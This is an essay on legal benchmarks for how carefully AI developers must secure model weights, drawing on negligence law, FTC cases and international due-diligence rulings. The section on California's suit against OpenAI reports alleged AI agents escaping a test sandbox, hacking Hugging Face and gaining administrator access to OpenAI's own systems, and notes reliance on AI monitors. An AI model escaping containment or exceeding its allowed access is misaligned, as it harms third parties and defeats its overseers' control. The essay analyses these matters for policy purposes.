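Part of the case against the tug owner was that a radio set cost little and could save a whole cargo. In 1947 Hand turned this kind of comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about another lost barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

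B < P × L.

Few security controls reduce the chance of theft to zero, so for weights P is best read as the amount by which a control lowers that chance. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $200 million in lost business and cost everyone else $2 billion. The developer is considering two controls separately: a device that limits how fast data can leave its servers, and a completely isolated network. All figures here are invented.

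| | Output limiter | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, including slower research | $8 million | $500 million |
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 3 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Yearly saving, counting only the developer's loss | $6 million | $8 million |
| Yearly saving, counting everyone's loss | $66 million | $88 million |

A developer that considered only its own losses would reject the limiter, because it would spend $8 million to save $6 million. Under Hand's test, rejecting the limiter would be negligent, because it would save everyone a combined $66 million. FERC had a similar objection when it stopped American utilities from judging their own cybersecurity by "reasonable business judgment". Hand's test doesn't require every possible control, though, and would require the isolated network only if a theft did more than $12.5 billion of damage.

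Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a court doesn't always need a precise figure. In this example the limiter would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of theft by just 0.4 percentage points, so two experts could disagree widely about its effect and still reach the same conclusion. Whether the isolated network would pay for itself depends almost entirely on how much harm a stolen model could do.

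A plaintiff could cite developers' own public statements about that harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit that four non-profits brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, quotes Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale. In that filing, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. The statement is about AI incidents in general, not theft, but after making it Anthropic would find it awkward to argue in court that the possible loss was small.

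### Custom as evidence

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, states the modern rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Following the custom of the trade is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find the defendant negligent. Departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but the jury may still clear the defendant. Doctors are the main exception, since many courts judge them largely by their profession's customs.

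In practice, judges hesitate to reject an industry's customs. Under one later opinion, excerpted in the legal database vLex, courts would do so only when new technology has made a custom look negligent. In *Poignant v. United States* (1955), a judge on Hand's old court complained that his colleagues seemed to require an injured plaintiff to show that comparable ships generally had chutes. A developer that does what its rivals do therefore has a good defence, though not a complete one.

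For weights, the rule would probably work differently at different levels of protection. RAND's experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2, so a plaintiff could present those measures as the custom of a well-run technology company. A developer that let staff keep copies of the weights on their laptops would then have to explain why it hadn't followed that custom. At higher levels, developers would be in a similar position to the tugs in 1928. If two of five leading developers had fitted hardware limits on outgoing data, a court could find that the other three had been too slow to adopt them.

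Under this approach, the least careful firm does not set the benchmark. A firm that adopts a good control early makes it harder for other firms to argue that the control is impractical. The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones would give OpenAI little protection in court. Even if OpenAI showed that it had followed its published policy and was still more careful than the rival, a jury could find both companies negligent.

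A plaintiff has a harder case when every developer lacks the same control. Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days. A court could still find the whole industry careless, but it would need evidence that a better defence was available and affordable. A plaintiff would probably not find such evidence for a level as demanding as SL5.

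### Breaking one's own stricter rule

Most American courts let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own policy, but they do not treat the violation as proof of negligence, because making every internal rule a legal duty would encourage firms to write fewer and weaker ones.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, decided by the Indiana Supreme Court in 2002, a customer who had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store relied on the company's manual for dealing with spills. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat the manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had to judge Wal-Mart by what a reasonable shopkeeper would do, and a company may ask more of its staff than ordinary care requires.

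Negligence law would therefore treat the two hypothetical developers from the SB 53 discussion quite differently than the act does. Firm A's missed test attack would count against it, but the plaintiff would also have to show that a careful firm would have run the test and that the test would probably have exposed the weakness the thieves used. Firm B kept its two modest promises, but a jury could easily find it careless for letting nearly everyone at the company access the weights.

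California law, however, presumes negligence when a defendant has violated a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Firm A violated SB 53 by departing from its own framework, so a plaintiff might argue that the presumption applies. Firm A would reply that the legislature did not choose the rule the firm broke. If the court accepted the plaintiff's argument, the more careful of the two firms would start the case at a disadvantage, which is the result the Indiana court wanted to avoid.

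A framework may matter more as evidence of what the developer foresaw. Firms often argue that a criminal, not the firm, is responsible for the harm, but this defence is weak when the crime was foreseeable. A developer that has published a plan for stopping thieves can hardly claim that theft was unforeseeable. The same applies to attackers that a policy excludes. Anthropic's security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which shows that Anthropic considered them and decided not to promise protection against them.

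### LabMD and the order that nobody could enforce

A jury can decide after a loss that a firm's security was unreasonable. Courts have more difficulty ordering a firm to have reasonable security in future, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, learned in a case about a small medical laboratory.

LabMD tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. The manager shared a documents folder, and from July 2007 other users of the file-sharing network could download a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

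The FTC can prohibit "unfair" business practices. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles Hand's comparison of costs and risks. In 2016 the FTC concluded that LabMD's security had been unreasonable. It ordered the company to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme, with an independent assessment every two years, according to Mondaq's *11th Circuit sides with LabMD in challenge to FTC*. The order was to last at least 20 years.

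Judge Tjoflat (2018), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck down the Commission's order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was unfair to consumers, but he objected that the order imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD has failed to adopt some measure, x. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y, and then for z, and the court would end up running the company's security.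 LabMD faced penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day, so in fairness it had to know in advance what would incur them.

Tjoflat thought that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow, easily enforced order requiring LabMD to prevent staff from installing unauthorised programs. LimeWire was running on the billing manager's computer even though LabMD's own policy forbade it. That policy helped identify one specific failure that a judge could order the company to correct, although it did not define reasonable care.

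In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained that the agency had rewritten its data security orders in 2019, partly because of LabMD. The earlier orders had imposed an open-ended duty. The new ones still required a comprehensive programme but also prescribed safeguards that matched the failures in each case, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for intrusions, regular software patches and encryption. To strengthen assurance, they required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and let the FTC see it, and a senior officer to certify compliance every year. They did not specify what kind of attacker the safeguards had to withstand.

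The same limit would apply to an order about model weights. An order to keep weights "appropriately secure" would result in the argument between two experts that Tjoflat described. A judge could check compliance with an order to record every copy in a registry, or to make it impossible to extract the weights in under six months. A developer's framework that promises only "reasonable measures" has the same defect as the order to keep weights "appropriately secure".

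*LabMD* does not invalidate every general security standard. Three years earlier, in *FTC v. Wyndham*, another federal appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group over repeated data breaches, and held that the group had fair notice that sufficiently poor security could be unfair. An open-ended standard is easier to defend as a basis for liability for past conduct, as in *Wyndham*, than as part of an order governing future conduct, as in *LabMD*.

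### California's case against OpenAI

The most important pending case on whether a developer took reasonable care began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The case concerns AI agents that escaped from a test environment. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI's weights were stolen in the attack.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, a very old claim against conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53, whose disclosure and enforcement rules reportedly did not cover the attack. The state might still try to use SB 53 in argument, because the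 Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. But the state's first big case about a frontier developer's safety practices relies mainly on statutes that legislators wrote with other industries in mind.

California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's own statements throughout. The company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. It had also assured the public that it tested its models under close monitoring in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, assurances Bonta calls misleading. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing control of its agents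 more than 80 times during testing.

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that had promised less would have less to answer for. SB 53 has the same weakness. The public nuisance claim requires the state to show that OpenAI interfered substantially and unreasonably with rights that the public shares. A firm could lose on that claim even if it had never published a safety policy. Bonta described the general duty at his press conference, saying that companies should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, whether the product is a car or a toy (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

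OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

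The first part of this reply resembles the tug owner's defence. If every leading developer struggles to contain its agents, that is some evidence that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but it doesn't settle whether the industry as a whole was careful enough. Evidence of industry custom could even hurt the defence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge might think the whole industry had been too slow to adopt better safeguards.

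California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using OpenAI's recent improvements to prove that the company was negligent earlier, so that firms aren't afraid to fix problems. The improvements may still affect what a judge orders the company to do next. Bonta wants an order that changes OpenAI's practices and makes it give up profits from the risky ones. The wording of that order will matter because, although LabMD doesn't bind a California state court, an instruction to test models "safely" would raise the same problem of vagueness.

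A judgment on the merits would be a useful but imperfect guide to a case about stolen weights. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, the kind of access a thief of weights would want. The court's findings on whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate could therefore apply to a theft case. Its findings on responsibility would be harder to apply, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas in a theft a criminal or a foreign state would come between the developer's mistake and the victim.

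### What a court can establish, and when

A court can reject the developer's own account of how much care was enough. Neither SB 53 nor a company policy gives anyone else that power. A court can decide that a careful firm would have planned for a stronger attacker, or installed a control that no statute mentions. It can also compel evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce its logs and make its engineers testify, and can punish it for refusing. The same power could reveal rival developers' practices that are redacted from their frameworks.

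Courts rule slowly. The barges sank in March 1928, and the appeal court ruled in July 1932. Tiversa downloaded LabMD's file in 2008, and the final ruling came ten years later, after the laboratory had closed. AI models and their defences change so fast that a judgment about security in 2026 might concern obsolete technology by the time it arrived. Many disputes would never produce such a judgment, because the parties settle or nobody can prove which stolen copy caused the harm, and a theft that the developer never notices will not reach court.

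A ruling also has limited reach, because a trial judge in San Francisco can bind OpenAI and the state of California, but not a judge in Texas or even another trial judge in the same city. Other officials are already acting separately. In August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced that 15 states were seeking answers about the same attack. Courts in different states could disagree about what careful testing requires.

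Foreign governments can sue too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Brazil could likewise sue an American developer if criminals used a model stolen from that developer to shut down Brazilian hospitals. If Brazil won, the judgment would establish what the developer should have done, but not whether the US government had supervised it carefully enough, which depends on the care that states owe one another under international law.

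## International rulings on how much care a state owes

A foreign government that wants to hold a developer's home state responsible for a theft of model weights has to rely on international law. The most relevant rule is the duty to prevent harm to other states, which requires a state to exercise due diligence over what private people and companies do on its territory. No tribunal or government appears to have said that this duty covers weights stolen from a private firm. If the duty did cover them, the required level of care would come from a line of rulings, beginning in 1872, in which tribunals refused to let a state's own laws or habits decide how careful it had to be.

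### Whether the duty covers stolen weights

UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the duty through several classic cases. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible after fumes from a private smelter damaged land in the US state of Washington. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it had not warned British warships about mines in its waters. The Court wrote that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

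UNIDIR derives two conditions from these cases. The state must have power over the source of the risk, and it must know of the risk or anticipate it. The first condition is easy to satisfy, because a government can regulate a developer on its territory, but the second is harder. The US government knows that foreign spies want American models, but it may not know that a particular company guards its weights badly.

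States have accepted only a weak version of the duty for computer networks. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts described a voluntary norm under which a state should take feasible steps against harmful activity once it knows of the activity or has been notified in good faith. The norm does not require a state to monitor everything on its networks. According to UNIDIR, states still disagree about whether the duty binds them, and about how much they must know and how serious the harm must be for it to apply.

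This norm also fits the theft of weights poorly, because it concerns attacks launched from or through a state's territory. When hackers steal weights from a company in California, the target is in the United States, but the hackers may work in a second country and use the model against a third. The norm would clearly apply to the United States only if the thieves ran the stolen copy on American servers.

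The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that develops international law for the UN General Assembly, set out a broader rule in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm from dangerous but lawful activities. However, they cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", such as fumes or floodwater. Stolen model weights cross the border as data and cause no harm until someone decides to use them. A tribunal could extend the principle to weights, but it would have to go beyond the text.

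Some scholars derive a wider duty from human rights law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the right to life, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied even to natural disasters. It adds the Inter-American Court's view that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad caused by activities on its territory, and concludes that states must address threats to life from AI development within their borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is more cautious about what the law can achieve. It describes AI harms that no single state has the capacity to regulate or compensate, and warns that rivalry between states limits cooperation. Both works discuss AI in general, and a claim over stolen weights would face the further objection that a criminal or a foreign state, not the developer, chose to cause the harm.

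The International Law Commission may eventually clarify how much care a state owes. It made due diligence a separate topic in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced an introductory report in 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, agreed with Ridings that it was too early to settle the concept's legal character. He also asked for more work on what a state "ought to have known", and suggested that better technology raises that threshold. On this view, a government with a capable cybersecurity agency could not excuse itself by saying it never asked how its developers protect their weights.

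### The Alabama and the care a government uses at home

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, and a British statute of 1819 prohibited equipping warships for either side. In 1862 a Liverpool shipyard was building the ship later named *Alabama* for the Confederacy. American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government, but its order to detain the ship came too late. The ship sailed unarmed to the Azores, where two other ships delivered its equipment and weapons. It then reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

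The case resembles a theft of weights more closely than the cases about fumes or mines do. A private firm made something dangerous, it left the country before it harmed anyone, and other people then used it against a third party. Two important differences are that the shipyard was working for the people who used the ship, whereas a developer is a victim of the theft, and that Britain's duty came from the law of neutrality in wartime.

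Britain at first refused arbitration, saying it was the sole guardian of its own honour, according to *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014), a survey for the International Law Association. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington it agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators. The treaty gave them three rules, two of which required a neutral government to use "due diligence", for instance to stop anyone from fitting out a ship if the government had reasonable grounds to believe the ship would attack a friendly country. Britain denied that these rules had been law during the war but let the arbitrators judge it as if it had promised to follow them. International tribunals still need a state's consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

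The treaty did not define due diligence. Lord Cairns complained in the House of Lords that the phrase "by itself means nothing", and asked what standard anyone could measure it by. He said that what was diligent for one power might not be diligent for a greater one.

Britain's written case proposed that a state lacked due diligence if it failed to use the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns" and could reasonably be expected to use in international matters. The London Gazette's *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel* added that Britain could owe the United States only what a known rule of international law required or what Britain had itself undertaken. If the duty came from an undertaking to enforce British law, British law set the measure of diligence. If it came from international law, a state needed only to have laws that made reasonable provision,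 as far as was "ordinarily practicable", and to use them in time.

This argument had some force. A government that respects the law can't seize a private ship just because a foreign diplomat wants it to, and British judges had read the 1819 statute narrowly. In the case of another ship, the *Alexandra*, they held that proving a vessel was built for hostile use did not prove that anyone had equipped it. Counsel also accused the Americans of inconsistency. The London Gazette records counsel as arguing that the United States had treated its own laws as the proper measure of its diligence when foreign governments complained about ships fitted out in American ports.

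In its case, published by the State Department as *The duties which Great Britain, as a Neutral, should have observed*, the United States argued that diligence should be "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state concerned. It held that a country's own law was evidence of what the country thought it owed others but did not limit the duty, and that a neutral government had to amend laws that were too weak. The Americans noted that Britain had rejected their repeated requests to amend its law during the Civil War, then passed a stronger act in 1870, when France and Germany were fighting.

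### The tribunal's answer

The Alabama claims tribunal, in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, largely accepted the American standard in September 1872. The tribunal held that neutral governments had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that their failure would create for the countries at war. It found that Britain had failed to do so with the *Alabama* because, despite warnings, it took no effective measures in time. Britain's later pursuit of the ship achieved nothing, and its colonies then admitted the ship to their ports.

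The arbitrators also ruled that Britain could not excuse a lack of diligence by pleading the "insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". If the same rule applied to model weights, a state that leaves security to its developers would lose its most obvious defence. The United States, for example, could not answer a complaint by saying that no federal law allowed it to demand more than a developer had promised.

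A court in Nassau, in the British Bahamas, had cleared another Confederate cruiser, the *Florida*, under local law, but the arbitrators held that this did not relieve Britain of responsibility. Likewise, a San Francisco court's finding that a developer had complied with SB 53 would not settle whether the United States had met its international duty.

The standard was demanding, but it did not make Britain responsible for every Confederate ship. The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain over five other cruisers. They also found no failure when the *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel. But a majority of three to two held Britain responsible after the ship secretly recruited men in Melbourne, requiring more care once the danger was easier to see.

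Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, had agreed with his colleagues that Britain failed to take enough care over the *Alabama*, but he refused to sign the award.

The tribunal offered no way to calculate "exact proportion". The arbitrators could rely on specific warnings and a late order, so they did not have to decide how many guards a shipyard needs or how often an official should inspect it. A tribunal could use the same method if a government had learned of a planned theft of weights and done nothing, but it would need more than that to judge whether the developer's ordinary defences were good enough.

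### A well-administered government

In the early twentieth century, tribunals applied the same approach to cases in which criminals had attacked foreigners. French and Stephens identify several factors in these cases, including how well the state controlled the area, how predictable the harm was, and how important the threatened interest was. In one claim against Mexico, it mattered that the American victim had told the authorities about a threat beforehand.

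An international standard can be low. In the *Neer* claim of 1926, the commission held that a government broke the law only if its treatment of a foreigner amounted to an outrage, bad faith, wilful neglect of duty, or a failure obvious to every reasonable person. A tribunal that applied this test to the security of model weights could reject a state's own standard and still excuse rather poor supervision.

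The tribunal in *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990) stated the comparison more clearly, finding Sri Lanka liable because it had not taken the "reasonable measures of prevention which a well-administered government could be expected to exercise". A shrimp farm in which the Hong Kong company AAPL had invested was damaged during an operation against insurgents in January 1987. AAPL could not prove that government forces had done the damage, but Sri Lanka could have taken steps to prevent it, for instance by asking the company to remove suspected insurgents from its staff before attacking.

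French and Stephens call this kind of standard objective because it compares a state's conduct with that of a diligent state. Under a subjective standard, such as a promise to treat foreign investors as well as local ones, a state complies even if it treats both groups badly, as long as it treats them equally. If the objective standard applied to model weights, a government couldn't defend itself by arguing that it supervised all its developers equally lightly. AAPL's claim rested on a treaty that protected foreign investors inside Sri Lanka, so the ruling applies only by analogy to harm that crosses a border.

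### Vigilance, new knowledge and greater risk

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared by the two countries. The ICJ held that diligence required a state to adopt suitable rules, exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and maintain administrative control over public and private operators, such as by monitoring what they do. A state that required its developers to publish security frameworks but never checked their compliance would probably fall short.

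The ICJ distinguished a state's procedural failures from its failure to prevent harm. Uruguay had not properly informed the river commission of its plans, but the Court found no proof that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. The European Society of International Law's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes the judgment as ambiguous on how far the two kinds of duty are connected. In a later dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court held that before a state starts an activity that could hurt its neighbour, it must find out whether the activity risks significant harm.

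The next ruling concerned mining on the deep seabed, where a company needs a state to sponsor it. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained what the sponsoring state owes. *Fathoming Liability in the Context of Deep Seabed Mining* (2015) quotes the Chamber's description of due diligence as a "variable concept". Measures that are careful enough now may become inadequate in light of "new scientific or technological knowledge", and the standard must be "more severe for riskier activities".

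Both points matter for AI. Confidential computing was not ready for production use in 2024, so a government could hardly be called careless for not requiring it then. If the technology later became reliable, not requiring it might count against the government even if the law hadn't changed. A government would also owe more care over a model that can help make biological weapons than over one that can't.

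The Chamber also faced a version of the problem of the least careful firm, because mining companies could look for sponsors with weak rules. It warned that such "sponsoring States of convenience" would threaten uniform application of the highest standards. Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standards of diligence for rich and poor sponsors alike. If a tribunal followed this opinion, a small country that attracted AI developers with light supervision could therefore not expect a lower standard because of its size.

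A sponsoring state that has been diligent, however, does not have to pay for the damage. *Fathoming Liability in the Context of Deep Seabed Mining* points out that the loss then stays with the innocent state or falls on the area outside national control. The benchmark for diligence therefore determines who bears the loss as well as who was at fault.

### Self-set climate plans before the International Court

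The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025, the most recent of these rulings, deals with standards that states write for themselves. Under the Paris Agreement, each country prepares its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. A government might conclude that it can promise whatever it likes, as a developer can under SB 53.

The Court disagreed. The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) gives states only "limited discretion" over the content of their plans. Together, the plans must be capable of achieving the agreement's objectives, and the Court identified limiting warming to 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal. States must also carry out their plans with due diligence, under a standard the Court called "stringent".

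This reasoning depended on an objective that the parties had agreed on. A judge can compare national plans with a temperature limit, even if dividing the effort between countries is difficult. States have not agreed on a comparable objective for model weights, such as a maximum yearly chance of theft or an attacker that every developer must withstand. Without one, a tribunal could find that a developer's discretion has limits but would struggle to define them.

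Outside the climate treaties, the Court relied on a general customary duty to prevent environmental harm. A commentary from the University of Auckland quotes the Court as requiring states to use "all means reasonably available to them". A state's capabilities are a key factor in how much care it owes. This is closer to the American argument of 1872 about the strength of a great power than to the Seabed Chamber's equal treatment of rich and poor states. The countries with the most advanced AI developers also have some of the strongest intelligence services, so this factor would raise the care they owe.

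The opinion treats international rules and standards as relevant to due diligence, and considers treaty conference decisions, many of which are not binding in themselves. Under the opinion, compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state has substantially met its customary duties, while a state that has not joined them must show that its policies meet those duties. A treaty on weight security could place a similar burden on a country that did not join, but only if a customary duty already covered weights.

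### What a tribunal can measure without a technical rule

Under objective wording, a state can't escape responsibility by showing that its firms met their own standards, just as Britain couldn't by citing its own statute. The wording also weakens the excuse that every country supervises its developers badly, because a tribunal could ask what a well-administered government would have done. Hand similarly asked whether the whole tugboat trade had been too slow to fit radios.

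But the rulings differ in how much technical judgement they required. No engineer had to explain the failures when Britain acted late on clear warnings, Albania kept silent about mines, and Sri Lanka did not try an obvious and peaceful alternative. A government that knew a developer had no access controls and did nothing would be in a similar position.

Disputes about how good a technology should be are much harder, and tribunals have needed outside help with them. In *Trail Smelter*, the two countries asked the tribunal to decide what measures the smelter should adopt. Experts studied the fumes for several years, and the tribunal then set detailed limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ consulted a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp, which both sides had cited although neither is in Europe. The Court found no evidence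 that the mill fell short of it.

If a tribunal had to decide whether a government should have required RAND's SL3 or SL4, it would face this harder kind of dispute. As in the *LabMD* case, the word "reasonable" would not help it choose between opposing experts. It could commission a study, as in *Trail Smelter*, but a theft of weights could be harder to study than fumes, which can be sampled again. The logs may be incomplete, and the developer may have replaced the servers that held them.

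### How "generally accepted" rules become duties at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) supplies the detail on how to build and operate ships by referring to standards that other bodies write and revise. Lawyers call this a rule of reference. The convention requires each country to make its ships conform to "generally accepted" international rules, and requires its laws on pollution from those ships to have at least the same effect as such rules.

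The main such body is the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. Its pollution treaty, MARPOL, requires most large oil tankers to have double hulls, and generally lets ships discharge oily water from their engine rooms only if it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. An inspector can measure this, and a country that let its ships discharge at 100 parts per million couldn't defend itself by saying that the shipowners had followed their own policies.

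The tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration (2016) applied the method to safety at sea. Chinese government ships had crossed close in front of Philippine vessels at high speed near Scarborough Shoal. The tribunal held that the 1972 rules for preventing collisions were generally accepted, so breaching them also breached the convention. It therefore did not have to decide for itself how close one ship may safely come to another.

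Lawyers disagree about how many states must support a rule before it is generally accepted. For the main shipping rules, the disagreement seldom matters, because parties to MARPOL register nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage. A standard for model weights would achieve little if the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not accept it, even if a hundred other countries did.

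An equivalent for weights would need a treaty clause requiring states to make their developers meet generally accepted security standards, and a technical body to write those standards. The standards would have to be specific enough to check. They could set the minimum level of attacker that defenses must stop, limit how fast data may leave, and require testing by outsiders. Without such detail, the obligation could stay vague, like Resolution 1540's call for "appropriate effective" protection, which has remained undefined since 2004.

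The body would also have to revise its standards quickly. Under the maritime treaties, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless enough countries object, so one slow parliament can't delay the other countries. This procedure would be valuable for AI, but governments would have to accept in advance that security duties at home could change without a new vote.

Model weights are also harder for other countries to inspect than ships. Some shipowners register in countries with weak supervision, but their ships must still use foreign ports, where officials can inspect them and detain any that are unsafe. A developer never has to send its model weights abroad. The nearest equivalent to port inspection is control over market access, such as the AI Office's power to demand documents from foreign developers that sell in the EU. This gives no leverage over a developer that keeps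 its best model for internal use.

### Seoul, the G7 and the EU Code as possible standards

Existing documents could supply part of the missing rule. In October 2023, the G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima Process. Under its sixth action, developers should put robust security controls in place, which may include securing model weights. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to follow best practices that include "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

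| | Seoul commitments | G7 code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted it | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty | G7 governments, which invite companies to follow it | Developers that sign |
| Attacker | Insiders and hackers, with no level of skill | No minimum | Ten professionals with up to €1 million, and insiders |
| Controls | Left to the company | Limited access and a secure environment, among others | 25 objectives, each with a listed measure |
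| Proof | Public reports by the company | Voluntary reports by the company | Reports to the AI Office |

The Seoul commitments have the advantage of reaching beyond the West, since the first signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. But each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and writes its own framework, with advice from its home government where appropriate. A tribunal that used the commitments as a benchmark would therefore have only the developer's own framework to apply. It could at most hold that a state was careless if it let a leading developer operate without a framework.

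The G7 code has more authority as evidence of what governments expect, because governments adopted it. In it, they ask developers to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and to consider an insider-threat detection programme consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This standard is close to Britain's argument of 1872, but applied to a company instead of a government. It measures care by how the firm protects its own property, although a stolen model may do far more damage to other people than to the firm.

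The EU Code is the only one of the three that a tribunal could use to check a particular control. Following *Pulp Mills*, a tribunal might do so even in a case between two countries outside Europe, if both treated the Code as the industry's standard. The companies' signatures would help show that its measures are feasible. But a government could reply that it had no part in writing a European document, that signing is voluntary, and that a company's consent doesn't bind its home state. The United States would have a particularly good reason to object, because it abandoned a comparable list of controls in 2025.

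States could reduce these objections by endorsing a few parts of the Code. The G7, for example, could add to its own code of conduct the Code's minimum standard for the attackers a developer must be able to withstand, and ask governments to verify that developers meet it. The standard would still not be "generally accepted" as the law of the sea uses the term, because China is outside the G7. But it would give a tribunal evidence of what seven governments with advanced AI industries or strong regulators considered reasonable, and make it harder for any of them to argue for less. A higher minimum that covered theft by foreign intelligence services would require states to agree on how well a private company must protect its models against other states, including some that might be parties to the agreement.

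## One theft judged by each possible benchmark

Courts and international tribunals can refuse to judge a developer by its own standard, but they then need another benchmark. They could compare the developer with its least careful competitor, a typical one or the best one, or ask how dangerous its model was. An invented case shows how much the judgment of a single theft can depend on the benchmark.

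### Five developers and a crime syndicate

Suppose five developers hold models of similar ability. Each has chosen a security target on RAND's scale and achieves it:

- Alder and Birch chose SL2, which should stop professional hackers making a moderate effort.
- Cedar and Dogwood chose SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders.
- Elm chose SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state-backed groups.

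The firms are imaginary, but the spread is plausible. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some might have begun SL4. The speaker added that none of this is public.

A crime syndicate steals Birch's weights and uses the model to shut down hospitals abroad. Birch had kept every promise in its framework.

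If the benchmark is the lowest practice in the industry, Birch took enough care, because Alder does no more. But if the judge counts Birch among the firms being compared, the same rule would mean that no developer could ever be found careless, because none can fall below the lowest in a group it belongs to. Leaving Birch out would change the result only if all its competitors were more careful, and Alder isn't.

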